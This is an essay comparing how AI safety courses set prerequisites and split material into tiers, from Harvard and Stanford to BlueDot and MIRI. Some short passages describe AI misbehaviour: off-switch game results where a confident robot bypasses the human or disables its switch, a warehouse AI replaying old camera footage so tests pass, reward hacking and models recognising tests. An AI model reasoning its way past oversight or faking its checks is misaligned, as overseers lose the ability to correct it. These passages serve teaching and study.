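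Even well-prepared students were short of time. One wrote that with more than 150 pages of reading, people started skimming early. A beginner who also has to learn the vocabulary would probably skim sooner.

### Telling applicants what to expect

A clear requirement also protects students from enrolling in a course they can't follow. If a course is advertised as open to anyone but its second lecture depends on calculus, a beginner may find out only after the deadline for choosing something else. Barak's 2025 list was detailed enough that a student who recognised none of its terms would know the course wasn't for beginners. Besides proofs, probability and information theory, applicants had to know the difference between empirical loss, the average error on the training data, and population loss, the average error on all the data the model might be given. He also mentioned linear regression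 and principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which data vary most.

Homework Zero went further by letting applicants try the work. In 2025, students at Harvard and MIT who filled in an interest form received code and instructions for reproducing the emergent misalignment result, and the course refunded up to $40 of their computing costs. Applicants had to submit the homework to get a place, but Barak warned that submitting it didn't guarantee one. The staff received 274 interest forms for a class of about 65 students, or roughly four for every place, though some of the people who filled them in may never have done the homework.

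The homework is probably a better guide to the course than the list of subjects. It tests programming, training and measurement but not proofs or information theory. Fifteen students answered the evaluation's question about what background the course needs. About half named programming or hands-on experience with models, and none mentioned proofs or information theory. One student thought any background would do because the course "doesn't use any real math", while another thought mathematical ability was necessary "to truly understand the readings". Both could be right, since a lecture can leave out derivations that are essential to understanding a paper.

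Of the 32 students who rated the difficulty, none found the course very difficult, five found it difficult, 17 moderate, and ten easy or very easy. This suggests that most of those admitted had at least as much preparation as they needed. It doesn't show that a beginner would have coped, because the students who gave ratings had all passed the selection process.

Barak was less clear about the coursework. According to his page, he had not yet decided on the assignments when the term began. One student already had a team project in another course and hadn't planned for a second one. Others wanted to know earlier how the staff would grade them. Students can use an entry requirement to judge whether they can do the work, but they also need to know how much there will be and when.

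### Which Harvard sessions need the mathematics

The Harvard course covers much more than machine learning. While planning it, Barak wrote in *Call for suggestions* that he wanted to cover misuse, arms races, surveillance and bias as well as misalignment, learn from fields such as aviation and drug safety, and discuss policy. He called his aims "somewhat conflicting". Judging by their topics and readings, the 13 sessions of 2025 required quite different kinds of knowledge.

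| Sessions in autumn 2025 | Background that helps most |
|---|---|
| Language model training | Probability, calculus and reinforcement learning |
| Interpretability | Linear algebra and neural networks |
| Jailbreaks and security; scheming and reward hacking | Basic machine learning and experience with models |
| Recursive self-improvement (AI that helps to build better AI); economic impacts | Economics and statistics |
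| Model specifications (written rules for how a model should behave); content policies; emotional reliance and regulation; military and surveillance uses | Careful reading, and some law or politics |
| Introduction; capabilities and safety; possible futures and student projects | Depends on the discussion and the projects |

Only the first two sessions clearly need the mathematics of an undergraduate machine learning course. In the next two, a student with a conceptual grasp of training could follow most of the argument but would have trouble with the experiments. Proofs seem to have little use in any of the 13 sessions, so teachers who want them for the sake of theory would need a different syllabus.

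The course still covers a wide range of topics in 2026. Barak (2026) has published notes on the first six lectures, which cover an introduction, cyberattacks, language model training, recursive self-improvement, the economics of AI, and reward hacking. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson and Chad Jones gave the lecture on the economics of AI. A student who knows some economics but is new to machine learning would probably follow that lecture better than a machine learning student who knows no economics.

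Barak can still defend his requirement by pointing to the assignments. A student might understand most of the lectures without machine learning, but everyone had to reproduce a result and write a research paper. In practice, though, the prerequisite applied partly to groups, because students usually worked in teams of two to four. The staff judged the more open-ended projects on their motivation, their reviews of earlier work and their evaluations, so a law student could contribute a good deal if a teammate could train a model.

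At Princeton, the last two weeks before the final presentations covered regulation and economics, and the suggested readings included law review articles on antitrust and on liability for harm caused by AI. In those weeks the computer scientists lacked the background. Henderson set no legal prerequisite, presumably because a careful reader can get through a law review article slowly, while a reader without mathematics may be unable to get through a derivation at all. That difference is a reasonable ground for requiring mathematics but not law, though only for the weeks that contain derivations.

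### Able students and future policymakers

The main objection to a strict prerequisite is that it keeps out able students who haven't taken the required courses, including people who will later write the rules for AI. This objection is weaker for a popular seminar, which has to turn people away anyway. Barak received 274 expressions of interest and would have had to turn most of those students away even without a prerequisite. A lottery would have given places to students who couldn't do the assignments while refusing others who could.

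Homework Zero at least gave self-taught applicants a chance, but it favored people who had free time in July, and the computing refund didn't help applicants with full-time summer jobs.

The prerequisite doesn't appear to exclude younger students. The teaching assistant doubted that the 2025 course would have gone as well with undergraduates only, because it relied on students who wanted to learn and could cope with loose instructions. However, the students who wrote notes for the 2026 lectures include two second-year undergraduates, both studying computer science and statistics. They also include two students on a joint science and business degree, one of whom used to be a machine learning engineer at Meta. These few students suggest that age and career plans matter less than technical experience, which a law student may lack.

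Defenders of prerequisites often rely on the fact that future policymakers can learn about AI elsewhere. Harvard and MIT let each other's students register for courses, so a student whom Barak turns away could apply to take MIT's *C42 AI Alignment*. This undergraduate class is taught by a political scientist and a researcher who works across political science and computing. It is open to everyone, and some knowledge of algorithms and probability is helpful but not required. The *Introductory AI Policy Fellowship* (2026), which appears to belong to Harvard's AI safety student group, has no homework, and its participants discuss liability and export controls over a weekly dinner.

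Some instructors outside computer science also prefer students who arrive prepared. Harvard Law School's *Debates on Frontier Artificial Intelligence Governance* may better suit students who want to work on technology policy or practise technology law. Its instructors decide whom to admit and prefer students who have already taken a course on technology and, ideally, have some background in AI.

This answer works for a university with many AI courses, but it is much weaker where a computer scientist teaches the only one. If that course requires machine learning, law and public policy students may learn nothing about AI safety, and the class time saved by not teaching background doesn't make up for that. The same teacher could reasonably require more background at Harvard than at a small college.

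Prepared students also lose something when all their classmates have the same training. A class of programmers can measure how often a model breaks its content policy, but may not notice that the policy is too vague for a moderator to apply. A teacher who wants both skills in the class could keep a few places for applicants who submit a policy analysis instead of an experiment, and put each of them in a project team with programmers. In Barak's course, such a student would be lost for much of the session on language model training and some of the one on interpretability, but could participate fully in most of the others.

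## The case for more mathematics

Barak requires experience with proofs, although his sessions hardly use them. Some teachers would keep that requirement and use more proofs in the sessions. They think the hardest question in alignment is how to control systems far more capable than people. Nobody can experiment on a system that doesn't exist yet, so researchers have to reason about it in advance. Training a classifier and measuring its errors does little to prepare students for that.

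### From MIRI's research guide to RAISE

The non-profit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was an early proponent of this view. Nate Soares's guide for newcomers, *A Guide to MIRI’s Research*, has changed little since 2015. The basics he recommends include set theory (the study of collections, used to express most of modern mathematics), logic, computability (the study of what programs can and can't do) and probability. He wrote that the institute's work looked "much more like pure mathematics than software engineering or practical machine learning". He accepted that engineers often build something that works before anyone can explain it, but thought this imprudent for systems that might become superintelligent.

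One example concerns a machine inside a box that drops a ball into one of two chutes. Someone who knows exactly how the machine works but has no time to trace its movements can't say where the ball will fall. Standard probability theory can't describe this uncertainty, because it assumes that people know every consequence of what they know. An AI system that has to predict another program would often be in the same position. A student who has used probability only to train models could easily miss this limitation.

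In May 2018 a small group called RAISE began publishing a prerequisites course on much the same subjects. It took over material that Erik Istre and Trent Fowler had written and then abandoned in 2015. Each module included assigned textbook chapters and ended with exercises. The group hoped to teach 80 per cent of the relevant concepts in a bachelor's degree with 20 per cent of the material. Level 1, on truth tables and methods of proof, had 45 pages of reading and could take a beginner ten hours.

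According to RAISE's launch post, *Soon*, students who finished the course should be ready "to understand most of the work in AI Safety". A reader asked whether this included the work of OpenAI and DeepMind, because the outline contained no machine learning. One of the course's developers replied that he had studied only the foundations of mathematics, so MIRI's approach was the natural place to start. Nine months after the launch, the *AI Safety Prerequisites Course* still listed set theory, computability and logic, with machine learning to come later. The list therefore reflected its teachers' own education at least as much as any survey of what researchers used.

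MIRI later became less sure that newcomers should start this way. In 2019 it advised programmers to apply for its workshops and engineering jobs, and said they needed no knowledge of its research. The same update quotes Scott Garrabrant, who worked on MIRI's theory, as saying that introductory classes in every branch of mathematics had helped him, but later classes much less. By June 2022 MIRI was hiring fewer people and sending readers to other guides, including one by John Wentworth.

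### Wentworth on what to study and whom to recruit

Wentworth works on theories of agency, which concern what it is for a system to pursue goals. His *Study Guide*, written by late 2021, recommends linear algebra, differential equations, convex optimisation and probability, followed by information theory, game theory, economics and biology, among many other subjects. He argues that researchers need to learn many fields, but each only well enough to recognise where its tools might apply. If one field's tools were enough to solve alignment, he reasons, somebody would already understand the problem.

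He also makes the most direct complaint about machine learning courses, writing that too many just show students how to call "magic black-boxes", which is "basically useless" for theoretical work. He wants students to build models from scratch, and suggests older courses that made them work out the gradients by hand.

However, Wentworth often recommends skipping formal prerequisites, and he advises students to avoid the standard first courses in analysis, abstract algebra and topology. A reader objected that these are the foundations of modern mathematics and that advanced material makes more sense when learned in the right order. Wentworth answered that the introductory classes spend too long on dull material and that later ones review the useful parts. Another reader pointed out that nobody could cover his whole list in a reasonable time. Wentworth agrees that nobody has to, so he wouldn't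 use the list as an entry requirement.

Three years later, in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he argued that the wrong people were entering the field. He imagined two new researchers. Alice works on extracting the information a model has learned, realises that she is making no progress, and leaves for policy work. Bob works on an easier problem, produces some small results and keeps his funding. He argued that this pattern, repeated over many careers, fills the field with people working on easy problems. He blamed student clubs in the effective altruism movement for recruiting "pretty standard STEM majors", and said progress on the hard problems takes roughly the ability and knowledge of a "physics postdoc". He had tried to train people to that level and concluded that nothing replaces years of technical study.

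If he is right, no introductory course can prepare students for the research he cares about, whatever its prerequisites. The most a teacher could do is tell strong physics and mathematics students that the problems exist. But his evidence is mainly his own experience. He acknowledges that he assumes the field has failed and is speculating about other people's motives. One reviewer wrote that he had misdescribed the technical background of participants in MATS, a research training programme, and that it is often right to choose problems on which progress is possible. The selection he describes could also affect theorists, since Bob could keep his funding by proving small theorems about unrealistic models.

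### The Iliad programmes of 2026

Wentworth gave the attendees of ILIAD, a conference on the mathematics of alignment, as an example of people who could make progress. The conference's organisers, also called Iliad, now run the Iliad Intensive, a full-time course that normally lasts four weeks. According to Iliad's *Announcing* (2026), they planned six rounds between April and November 2026 and choose participants by "estimated mathematical strength". They accepted 16 of 40 applicants for the April round. They told applicants to expect more mathematics and less coding than at ARENA, a bootcamp in machine learning engineering for AI safety.

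The organisers mainly look for degrees in mathematics, physics or theoretical computer science. Here too, the actual requirement was lower than the description suggests. One person asked about applying with university courses in calculus and probability, plus self-taught linear algebra and real analysis. An organiser replied that this would probably have been enough in April, though the standard might rise.

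Participants cover one topic a day, such as reinforcement learning, game-playing systems that debate each other, or the geometry of a model's training. The module on reward learning shows what mathematics can add to the conceptual account of RLHF. It includes a proof that RLHF would give a model the right objective if people's choices followed a particular formula. Under that formula, people pick the better of two answers with probability 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is how much better it is and e is the constant 2.718. A difference of 1 gives 73 per cent and a difference of 3 gives 95 per cent. People may make mistakes, provided they make fewer as the difference grows. If patients instead tend to prefer whichever medical answer sounds more confident, the proof no longer applies. Students who follow the proof learn not only that human raters can be wrong but which of their errors can give the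 model the wrong objective.

The curriculum also includes results that count against theory. In a module on interpretability, participants learn that strict proofs about a network's behaviour give guarantees too weak to be useful, even for simple models. Iliad has also been criticised for how it explains why capable agents would act as if they had consistent goals. The usual argument is that an agent that prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay for each swap and end up where it started with less money. A reader who had written a well-known criticism of this argument complained that the course repeated it without mentioning the criticism. The mathematics is simple and the dispute is over what it implies about real systems, so stronger algebra would not help participants settle it.

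Iliad has since added three groups to its research fellowship because "Timelines are short", meaning that very powerful AI may arrive soon. Short timelines are hard to reconcile with the view that researchers need years of study. Like Wentworth, Iliad responds by recruiting people who have already done the studying, which leaves little role for an introductory course.

### Two university courses

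Stanford's *MS&E338 Aligning Superintelligence* is for a technical audience and puts "special emphasis on formalizing ideas". The teachers recommend one graduate course in machine learning and one course on agents, which could be in reinforcement learning, decision analysis or economics. Their course notes begin with the foundations of reinforcement learning, then cover reward hacking and agents that are uncertain about their reward. The notes leave out misuse, bias, misinformation and the organisation of society after superintelligence, which make up much of an open course. Students may write an opinion paper or a review instead of research, so the notes probably require more mathematics than the assignments.

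The Fields Institute's course, taught by Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto, began on 14 September 2026. It has three hours of lectures a week and room for 60 students, who can attend in Toronto or online. It has no formal prerequisites, but the first suggested reading is the Iliad curriculum, which assumes deep learning, linear algebra, calculus, probability, information theory and some theoretical computer science. Judging by the topics of the ten teaching weeks, students need the following background in practice.

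| Week | Topic | What a student probably needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Trends in AI capability | Logarithms and basic statistics |
| 2 | Theory of deep learning | Linear algebra, multivariable calculus, probability and experience of neural networks |
| 3 | Stages of language model training | Probability, calculus and some reinforcement learning |
| 4 | Jailbreaks and attacks | A conceptual grasp of how models are trained |
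| 5 | Geometry of a model's activations | Confident linear algebra |
| 6 | Uses of interpretability | Linear algebra and knowledge of transformers |
| 7 | Games between AI agents | Expected value and, for programs that read each other's code, some logic |
| 8 | Supervising stronger systems | Probability and, for the proofs about debate, the theory of computation |
| 9 | Safety guarantees | Proofs, logic and statistics |
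| 10 | Agency and decision theory | Expected value and comfort with proofs |

In week 1, for instance, a student might learn that a model's error is proportional to computing power raised to the power −0.1. Ten times the computing power therefore multiplies the error by 10^(−0.1), or 0.79, a drop of about a fifth. Anyone who remembers school algebra can follow this. Week 2 is far harder, covering theories of learning, very wide networks and sudden changes during training. The Iliad Intensive spends about four days, or 26 hours, on these topics. Liokumovich has three hours, so he has to assume that students know much of the background or will read it on their own.

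A law student could follow weeks 1 and 4, and parts of 7 and 10, but would be lost in weeks 2, 5 and 6. A machine learning student would be comfortable in those three weeks but might struggle with the logic in week 9. A pure mathematician who has never trained a model would find weeks 3 to 6 difficult. Few students have the whole background, so a formal list of prerequisites would either exclude nearly everyone or leave something out.

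The grade depends entirely on a research project, which Liokumovich hopes will make a new contribution to the field. Students can choose a topic that suits them, so an economist could work on bargaining between AI agents without mastering the theory of deep learning. But every student needs enough skill in some branch of mathematics to produce something new in a term. Most graduate students in mathematics have that skill or are acquiring it.

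### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), one of the papers on Stanford's list, requires very little mathematics. It examines when a robot would have reason to leave its own off switch alone. The robot wants whatever is good for a human but isn't sure what that is. It can (1) take a planned action at once, bypassing the human, (2) switch itself off, or (3) defer by announcing the action and letting the human either allow it or press the switch.

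Suppose the robot believes the action is worth +1 to the human with probability 0.6 and −2 with probability 0.4. The human knows which.

- Acting at once yields 0.6×1 + 0.4×(−2) = −0.2 on average.
- Switching off yields 0.
- Deferring to a human who never errs yields 0.6×1 + 0.4×0 = 0.6, because the human stops the action whenever it would do harm.

A short proof shows that a robot does at least as well by deferring to a perfect human as by acting or switching itself off. Deferring gives the same result as acting if the action is good, and the same result as switching off if it is bad. It therefore does at least as well as both alternatives in every case, and so also on average. Its average is strictly higher whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad.

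Deferring benefits the robot only if the human's choice depends on what the action is worth. If the human tossed a coin to decide whether to press the switch, deferring would yield half of −0.2, or −0.1, on average, and the robot would do better to switch itself off.

Real people fall somewhere between perfect judgement and a coin toss. If the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, a good action goes ahead with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e. Deferring then yields 0.6(1 − e) − 2×0.4e = 0.6 − 1.4e. When e exceeds 3/7, or about 43 per cent, this is negative and the robot prefers to switch itself off.

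That is a safe way to fail, but it depends on the robot's doubts about the action. If the robot becomes 90 per cent sure that the action is good, acting now yields 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7, and deferring yields 0.9(1 − e) − 0.2e = 0.9 − 1.1e. The robot then does better to bypass the human if the human errs more than 2/11 of the time, about 18 per cent. If the robot is certain that the action is good, any chance of human error is enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the child a big red off switch. The same reasoning would lead a robot that is wrongly certain of its goal to ignore an adult.

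Later work changes the assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error, and finds that the robot's choice depends on five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) lets the human send messages about their preferences, and again finds that a robot leaves its off switch working only if it is uncertain about those preferences. More worryingly, *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) shows that when the robot and the human each see only part of the situation, the robot may have reason to disable the switch even if the human is perfectly rational.

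For example, a robot has either the standard or the trial version of an update for a hospital's computers. The standard version is always worth +1. The trial version is worth +1 on new computers and −5 on old ones. Only the robot knows which version it has, only the human knows how old the computers are, and neither can tell the other. All four combinations are equally likely. If the robot always asks before installing, a human with old computers expects (1 − 5)/2 = −2 and refuses, so the average result is 0.5. If the robot installs the standard version without asking and asks only about the trial version, the average rises to 0.75. No plan that always lets the human decide averages more than 0.5.

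A law student can check every step of this with expected value alone, and may be quicker than others to notice that the robot has taken over a decision that the hospital thought was its own. Students can also see the most important assumption without advanced mathematics: the robot in these games already has the goal of doing what is good for the human. Ensuring that a real system has this goal is the unsolved problem. A course can therefore teach a theorem, with its proof and limits, to students who don't know calculus. This supports teachers who want more proofs in an introductory course, but weakens the case for requiring more mathematics before students arrive.

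### How much mathematics experiments need

Much of alignment research consists of experiments, and researchers who run them reply that ordinary preparation is enough. ARENA, which trains people for this work, looks for good Python skills and some linear algebra, calculus and probability. A commenter on RAISE's launch post wrote in 2018 that an undergraduate computer science degree focused on machine learning was enough background for this kind of safety work. The commenter added that a graduate degree was more useful for learning how to do research than for the extra knowledge.

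An older essay, *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, argues that nearly all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and that progress on aligning these systems will probably come the same way. On that view, a student would learn more from a year of training models than from a year of set theory.

Wentworth's best answer is that an AI system could tamper with the sensors people use to check it. Suppose a system manages a warehouse and the staff watch it through cameras. If it learns to show them yesterday's recording, every test comes back clean, and the staff can no longer find faults and fix them. Past success with experiments is weak evidence about such a system, because in those experiments researchers could see when something had gone wrong. But the example doesn't show that pure mathematics would solve the problem. Researchers can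 build small models that tamper with their sensors and study how to catch them. For that work, students need to know how to train a model more than how to construct the natural numbers from sets, which RAISE's students did.

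## Courses divided into tiers and tracks

Teachers can also divide a course into tiers with different technical demands, so that law students and machine learning students need not do the same work. This eases the trade-off between accessibility, depth and breadth, because students who want depth can spend more hours on it while others stop earlier or study something else. Some organisers teach the tiers in sequence. Others run parallel tracks, or keep the class together and vary only the preparation or the final project.

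### BlueDot's sequence

BlueDot moved towards a sequence of courses after running two that were largely the same. In 2024, its alignment and governance courses each had about four weeks of introductory material, four weeks of core material and five weeks for a project. Someone who took both spent 26 weeks and covered much of the material twice, and some participants complained.

In September 2024 Adam Jones, a course specialist at BlueDot Impact, suggested splitting up its courses. In his *Modular AI safety courses proposal*, he wrote that longer courses lose more participants and that updating nearly identical sessions in two courses wasted staff time. He also thought BlueDot would judge borderline applicants better after seeing how they responded to the first sessions. He wanted a self-paced introduction that anyone could start at any time, followed by a choice of short core courses and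 a separate project course.

The following year, BlueDot Impact's *Course portfolio vision* set out three levels. The first was a two-hour introduction for everyone. The second had four parallel courses, including AGI Strategy for leaders and entrepreneurs and Technical AI Safety for machine learning engineers, and the third had advanced programmes. BlueDot has since moved AGI Strategy down a level and now recommends it to people of all backgrounds as the place to start.

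| Step | Hours | What entrants need | What they study |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Future of AI | 2, alone | Nothing | What AI can do and where it is heading |
| AGI Strategy | 25 | No technical background, but a successful application | Incentives, drivers of progress, risks and strategies |
| AI Foundations | 2, alone | School mathematics | How developers train language models |
| Technical AI Safety | 30 | The content of AI Foundations; AGI Strategy strongly recommended | Safer training, testing, interpretability and control |
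| Technical AI Safety Project Sprint | 25 | Coding skills; graduates of Technical AI Safety have priority | A small project of their own |

The law student could start with BlueDot Impact's *AGI Strategy*, which takes five days or five weeks. In each of its five units, students spend about three hours reading and writing and two hours in an online discussion with about eight others, led by an AI safety expert. Recent groups have included teachers, lawyers and engineers. In the last unit, students choose a direction, and BlueDot Impact points them to its more specialised courses. One of these, *Frontier AI Governance*, takes 40 hours and would be the obvious choice for someone interested in liability.

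If the law student chooses the technical branch instead, BlueDot Impact wants them to understand the basics of how developers train and fine-tune language models, and to know that progress depends on data, algorithms and computing power and that gradient descent optimises a network's reward function. These three points are also the key takeaways of the AI Foundations unit, which BlueDot designed for people with no technical background beyond school mathematics. The unit offers optional exercises on the mathematics of reinforcement learning, gradient descent and backpropagation.

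The law student can then join BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety*, which takes six days or six weeks. It covers methods for training safer models, tests for dangerous abilities, interpretability and ways to limit the damage if a model is unsafe. Participants read, write and discuss, so the teaching seems mostly conceptual. BlueDot Impact allots about two hours and 35 minutes of preparation to interpretability, which is enough to learn what researchers look for but leaves very little time to practise finding it.

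Only the last step calls for programming. In BlueDot Impact's *Technical AI Safety Project Sprint*, participants spend 25 hours on a project, such as reproducing a published finding or improving research code, and then publish a write-up. An expert meets them weekly to help them choose and narrow the project, but doesn't teach them to code. People who can't code may write a blog post instead. A newcomer would spend 84 hours on the whole sequence, about as long as two ordinary lecture courses.

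### Technical and policy tracks at Brown and Harvard

Brown AI Safety Team, a student group at Brown University, runs its technical and policy programmes side by side. Both meet for two hours a week, with about an hour of reading and an hour of discussion, and neither assigns homework. The technical programme is for students considering a career in safety research. In one round, probably autumn 2024, it began with an optional "Session 0" of videos and articles on machine learning, which students worked through on their own. Students who had taken Brown's machine learning courses could skip it, and anyone worried about their preparation could contact an organiser.

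The policy programme taught machine learning in class. Brown AI Safety Team (2025) scheduled eight sessions that autumn. The first three covered foundations, then machine learning, then an overview of the risks. The other five covered safety standards, the tools available to policymakers, control of computing power, regulation in different countries, and further proposals and careers. The technical programme also introduced machine learning, current trends in AI and the main risks at the start, but then moved on to research on misaligned AI.

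The policy students therefore got a discussion session on machine learning, while technical students who lacked the background had to study it alone. This makes sense if most technical students already know the material, but the policy track may be an easier introduction for a beginner who wants to do research.

The overlap between the tracks may be shrinking. The draft schedule in Brown AI Safety Team's *Spring 2026 BAIST Policy Program Syllabus* (2026) went straight from foundations to governance frameworks, with no session on machine learning. Only the session on auditing AI systems had an obvious technical side. The organisers described the schedule as "deeply under construction" and may have planned to include some machine learning in the foundations session.

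Harvard's AI Safety Student Team (AISST) sets different entry requirements for its technical and policy tracks. Participants in the technical track, the *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*, should know the basics of deep neural networks, reinforcement learning and stochastic gradient descent. The policy track requires no previous experience. In one draft of its syllabus, AISST filled the first week with about 57 minutes of machine learning material, including Buchanan's essay on the AI triad and 12.5 minutes of a video on neural networks.

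Students may join both Harvard tracks, and Columbia University's student group has the same rule, according to CAIAC's *Policy Fellowship*. A law student could therefore take the policy track in the autumn and the technical track in the spring, but would need to learn the basics of reinforcement learning in between.

### A bridging unit at MIT

MIT AI Alignment covers technical and governance topics in a single reading group. The group starts with a self-paced unit on machine learning, followed by eight weekly topics. Six mainly cover AI systems and their risks, one covers law and governance, and one covers research and careers. Students who need the machine learning unit therefore attend all the same discussions as those who don't.

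The unit seems to prepare students well for later material. In the interpretability week, they study linear probes, which use the dot product to score a model's internal vectors. If researchers have found that the direction (0.6, −0.8) separates true statements from false ones, a new statement with the vector (2, 1) scores 0.4 and counts as true, while one with the vector (1, 2) scores −1 and counts as false. Students have already seen this calculation if they have learned what a node in a neural network does.

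Organisers can also keep a bridging unit of basic material for a long time, which leaves them more time to update the weeks that change. Between spring and summer 2026, MIT AI Alignment replaced part of the interpretability week with newer topics, such as models that recognise when someone is testing them, but the description of the machine learning unit stayed the same.

But the bridging unit depends on students' motivation. The organisers assign no work outside the weekly meetings, so beginners have to make time for the unit on their own, probably before they have met anyone who could help.

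### One class with different projects at Stanford

Students in Stanford's CS120 all have the same lectures and readings, which are mainly technical papers. The second class of the quarter was an optional recap of AI and machine learning (Stanford, 2025), and the following week students studied reward functions and human preferences. They took weekly quizzes on the lectures and readings, and the teaching staff suggested guides for people who had never read an AI paper.

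The projects gave students more choice. They could run an experiment, review the literature or make policy recommendations. The staff allowed this range "to accommodate for different backgrounds". The first two pages and last half page of the write-up followed a common outline, while the middle depended on the kind of project. Students also had to use sources outside the reading list. An optional form matched students looking for partners, so a law student could find a programmer.

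The CS120 page lists no prerequisites. The Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Courses* list includes Introduction to AI Safety, which Max Lamparth teaches under another code. Its description is very similar to that of CS120, and it may well be the same course. Basic knowledge of machine learning "helps but is not required", according to that entry. Lamparth also teaches a governance course for students from all backgrounds, so Stanford has a less technical option.

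CS120's flexibility applies to only part of the grade. The project counted for a third and the quality of two peer reviews for a twelfth. The remaining seven twelfths, or 58 per cent, came from quizzes and any other work that all students did alike. Suppose a law student scored 95 on a policy project, 90 on the reviews and 70 on the rest. They would get 95/3 + 90/12 + 70×7/12 = 80, which was a B on the course's scale. With 95 on the rest, they would get about 95, an A. Students can't avoid the technical material by choosing a policy project, which is good for standards but makes the course's effective prerequisite higher than its projects suggest.

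### Choosing the right level

All these designs rely on students knowing which level suits them, and beginners may judge this badly. Someone who has watched a few videos about neural networks may think they understand gradient descent, while someone who did well in statistics may think they know nothing useful. Brown's rule about previous courses helps because students can check whether they meet it without rating their own knowledge. Harvard's technical track may go further by grouping participants according to experience.

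Jones wondered whether BlueDot should let people skip his proposed introduction. Exceptions for those who already knew the material would complicate the programme, and he suspected they would finish the automatically graded exercises quickly anyway. A short bridge unit can also use an exercise that prepared students finish quickly. An organiser could ask students to calculate one step of gradient descent on a simple loss and explain why the weight changed as it did. Students who can't calculate the step or explain the change should take the unit. Barak's Homework Zero is a much more thorough test, but most students would need longer to complete it than to take the two-hour unit.

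Taking AI Foundations unnecessarily wastes two hours, while skipping it when it was needed could spoil a 30-hour course. If an unprepared student would lose all 30 hours, the unit is worth taking whenever the chance of that is more than 2 in 30, or about 7 per cent. By the same calculation, the 25-hour AGI Strategy course is worth taking as preparation only if the chance of being lost without it is more than 83 per cent. This ignores whatever else people gain from AGI Strategy, but it supports BlueDot's choice to recommend that course strongly without requiring it.

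### Discussion between disciplines

Organisers who separate students by background also separate people who could correct one another. Suppose a policy group discusses a law that would require companies to test their models for deception. Someone who has studied the technical side might point out that a model can sometimes recognise a test and behave better during it. Without that person, the group might carefully write a rule that rewards companies for useless tests. A purely technical group might not ask who would enforce the rule or what evidence a court would accept.

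Harvard's policy track makes this more likely because its organisers try to group students with similar backgrounds. Harvard's technical track doesn't discuss the governance implications of alignment problems. Letting students join both tracks helps only the few who have time for both, and they would still discuss each subject with a separate group. Harvard and MIT have held joint workshops where participants discussed alignment and met researchers, but these are too infrequent to replace weekly discussions.

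BlueDot mixes participants first and separates them later. A law student in AGI Strategy spends ten hours in discussion with people who may be engineers or doctors before choosing a branch. MIT's reading group never separates its participants, so beginners may stay quiet in the technical weeks, and experienced students may get bored while someone explains backpropagation. Teachers could run separate tracks for most of the term and hold two or three joint sessions on cases that need both technical and non-technical knowledge, such as the law on testing.

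### How far a two-hour bridge goes

BlueDot tells applicants that AI Foundations will give them enough background for Technical AI Safety. AI Foundations takes about two hours, so it can't replace a machine learning course with 39 hours of lectures. Whether it is enough depends on what Technical AI Safety requires.

Two hours may be enough for a good deal of conceptual work. Suppose a reward model gives a flattering answer a score of 3 and an honest answer a score of 2. To keep the language model close to its original version, developers subtract a penalty for how far each answer strays from what that version would have written. The flattering answer strays by 2 units and the honest one by 0.5. If developers multiply the distance by 0.3, the flattering answer still scores higher, 2.4 to 1.85. If they multiply it by 1, the honest answer scores higher, 1.5 to 1. Students who know what a reward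 is can follow this simplified example and see why developers have to choose the multiplier carefully. They couldn't say how to measure the distance, or how much a large multiplier would reduce helpfulness.

The wording of the bridge matters too, because beginners have nothing else to compare it with. One of BlueDot's key takeaways is "A neural network has its reward function optimised through gradient descent." A law student might reasonably think this means that training improves the reward function itself. In mathematics, though, optimising a function means looking for the inputs that give its highest or lowest value. Developers normally hold the reward function fixed while gradient descent changes the model's weights. A student who has this backwards will struggle to understand reward hacking, in which the model exploits flaws in a reward function that training has left unchanged.

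The students in the next course also affect how well the bridge works. BlueDot aims Technical AI Safety mainly at researchers, software engineers and promising people early in their careers, although it encourages others to apply. In a group of eight, a law student might be the only one who first learned about gradient descent the previous weekend. An expert facilitator can explain a term when someone asks, but can't stop the conversation every few minutes.

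The largest gap in BlueDot's sequence comes before the Project Sprint, when several conceptual steps give way to practical work with no course in between that teaches coding. By then, the law student would have spent 59 hours on courses and might still never have written a program. The written project is a sensible alternative for someone who wants to work on policy, but someone who wants to do experiments would have to learn programming elsewhere before the sprint or a bootcamp such as ARENA. A teacher who copies this design for future researchers should add a programming course after Technical AI Safety, or tell students at the start that they will need one.

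### Staffing several levels

Sequences and tracks suit large organisations better than small ones. With 80 participants in groups of eight, BlueDot needs ten groups whether or not they all study the same material, so dividing them into two tracks adds no discussion time. A college with 12 interested students could teach them all in one group. Splitting them into two tracks, each with eight weekly two-hour meetings, would double the teaching hours from 16 to 32 and leave only six students in each group. Even large student groups run short of places. Harvard's two tracks have each had more than a hundred applicants, and the organisers have accepted about half.

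Small groups can borrow their materials, though. The student group BASIS tells its fellows that it adopted Harvard's policy syllabus and added its own readings. Landes (2026) confirms in *Running Versions of BlueDot Impact's Courses (2026)* that BlueDot still lets others run its curricula, usually without asking permission. In *Reading group for BlueDot AGI Strategy curriculum*, Dillan, a volunteer with a self-described non-technical background, planned two online groups that would each meet for an hour a day for a week and cover one unit a day.

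Borrowing works best for courses like AGI Strategy that people from any discipline can lead. It helps less with a technical track, because a facilitator who has read the same papers as the students may not be able to settle a disagreement about an experiment. A small department with one machine learning lecturer might do better to copy MIT or Stanford, because a single group with a self-paced unit, or one class with a choice of projects, needs only one timetable and one main teacher.

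Tiers can also reduce the duplicated work that Jones complained about. A department whose computer science, philosophy and law teachers each spend two weeks introducing AI safety could build one shared introduction and let each teacher start from there.

### Grading unlike projects

Letting students choose among different kinds of projects makes fair grading harder. Suppose a machine learning student spends 30 hours on an experiment and finds that the method doesn't work, while a law student spends 15 hours on a polished recommendation. Grading for polish will penalize the machine learning student for an honest negative result, while grading for technical difficulty will give the law student a low mark for a project the course invited.

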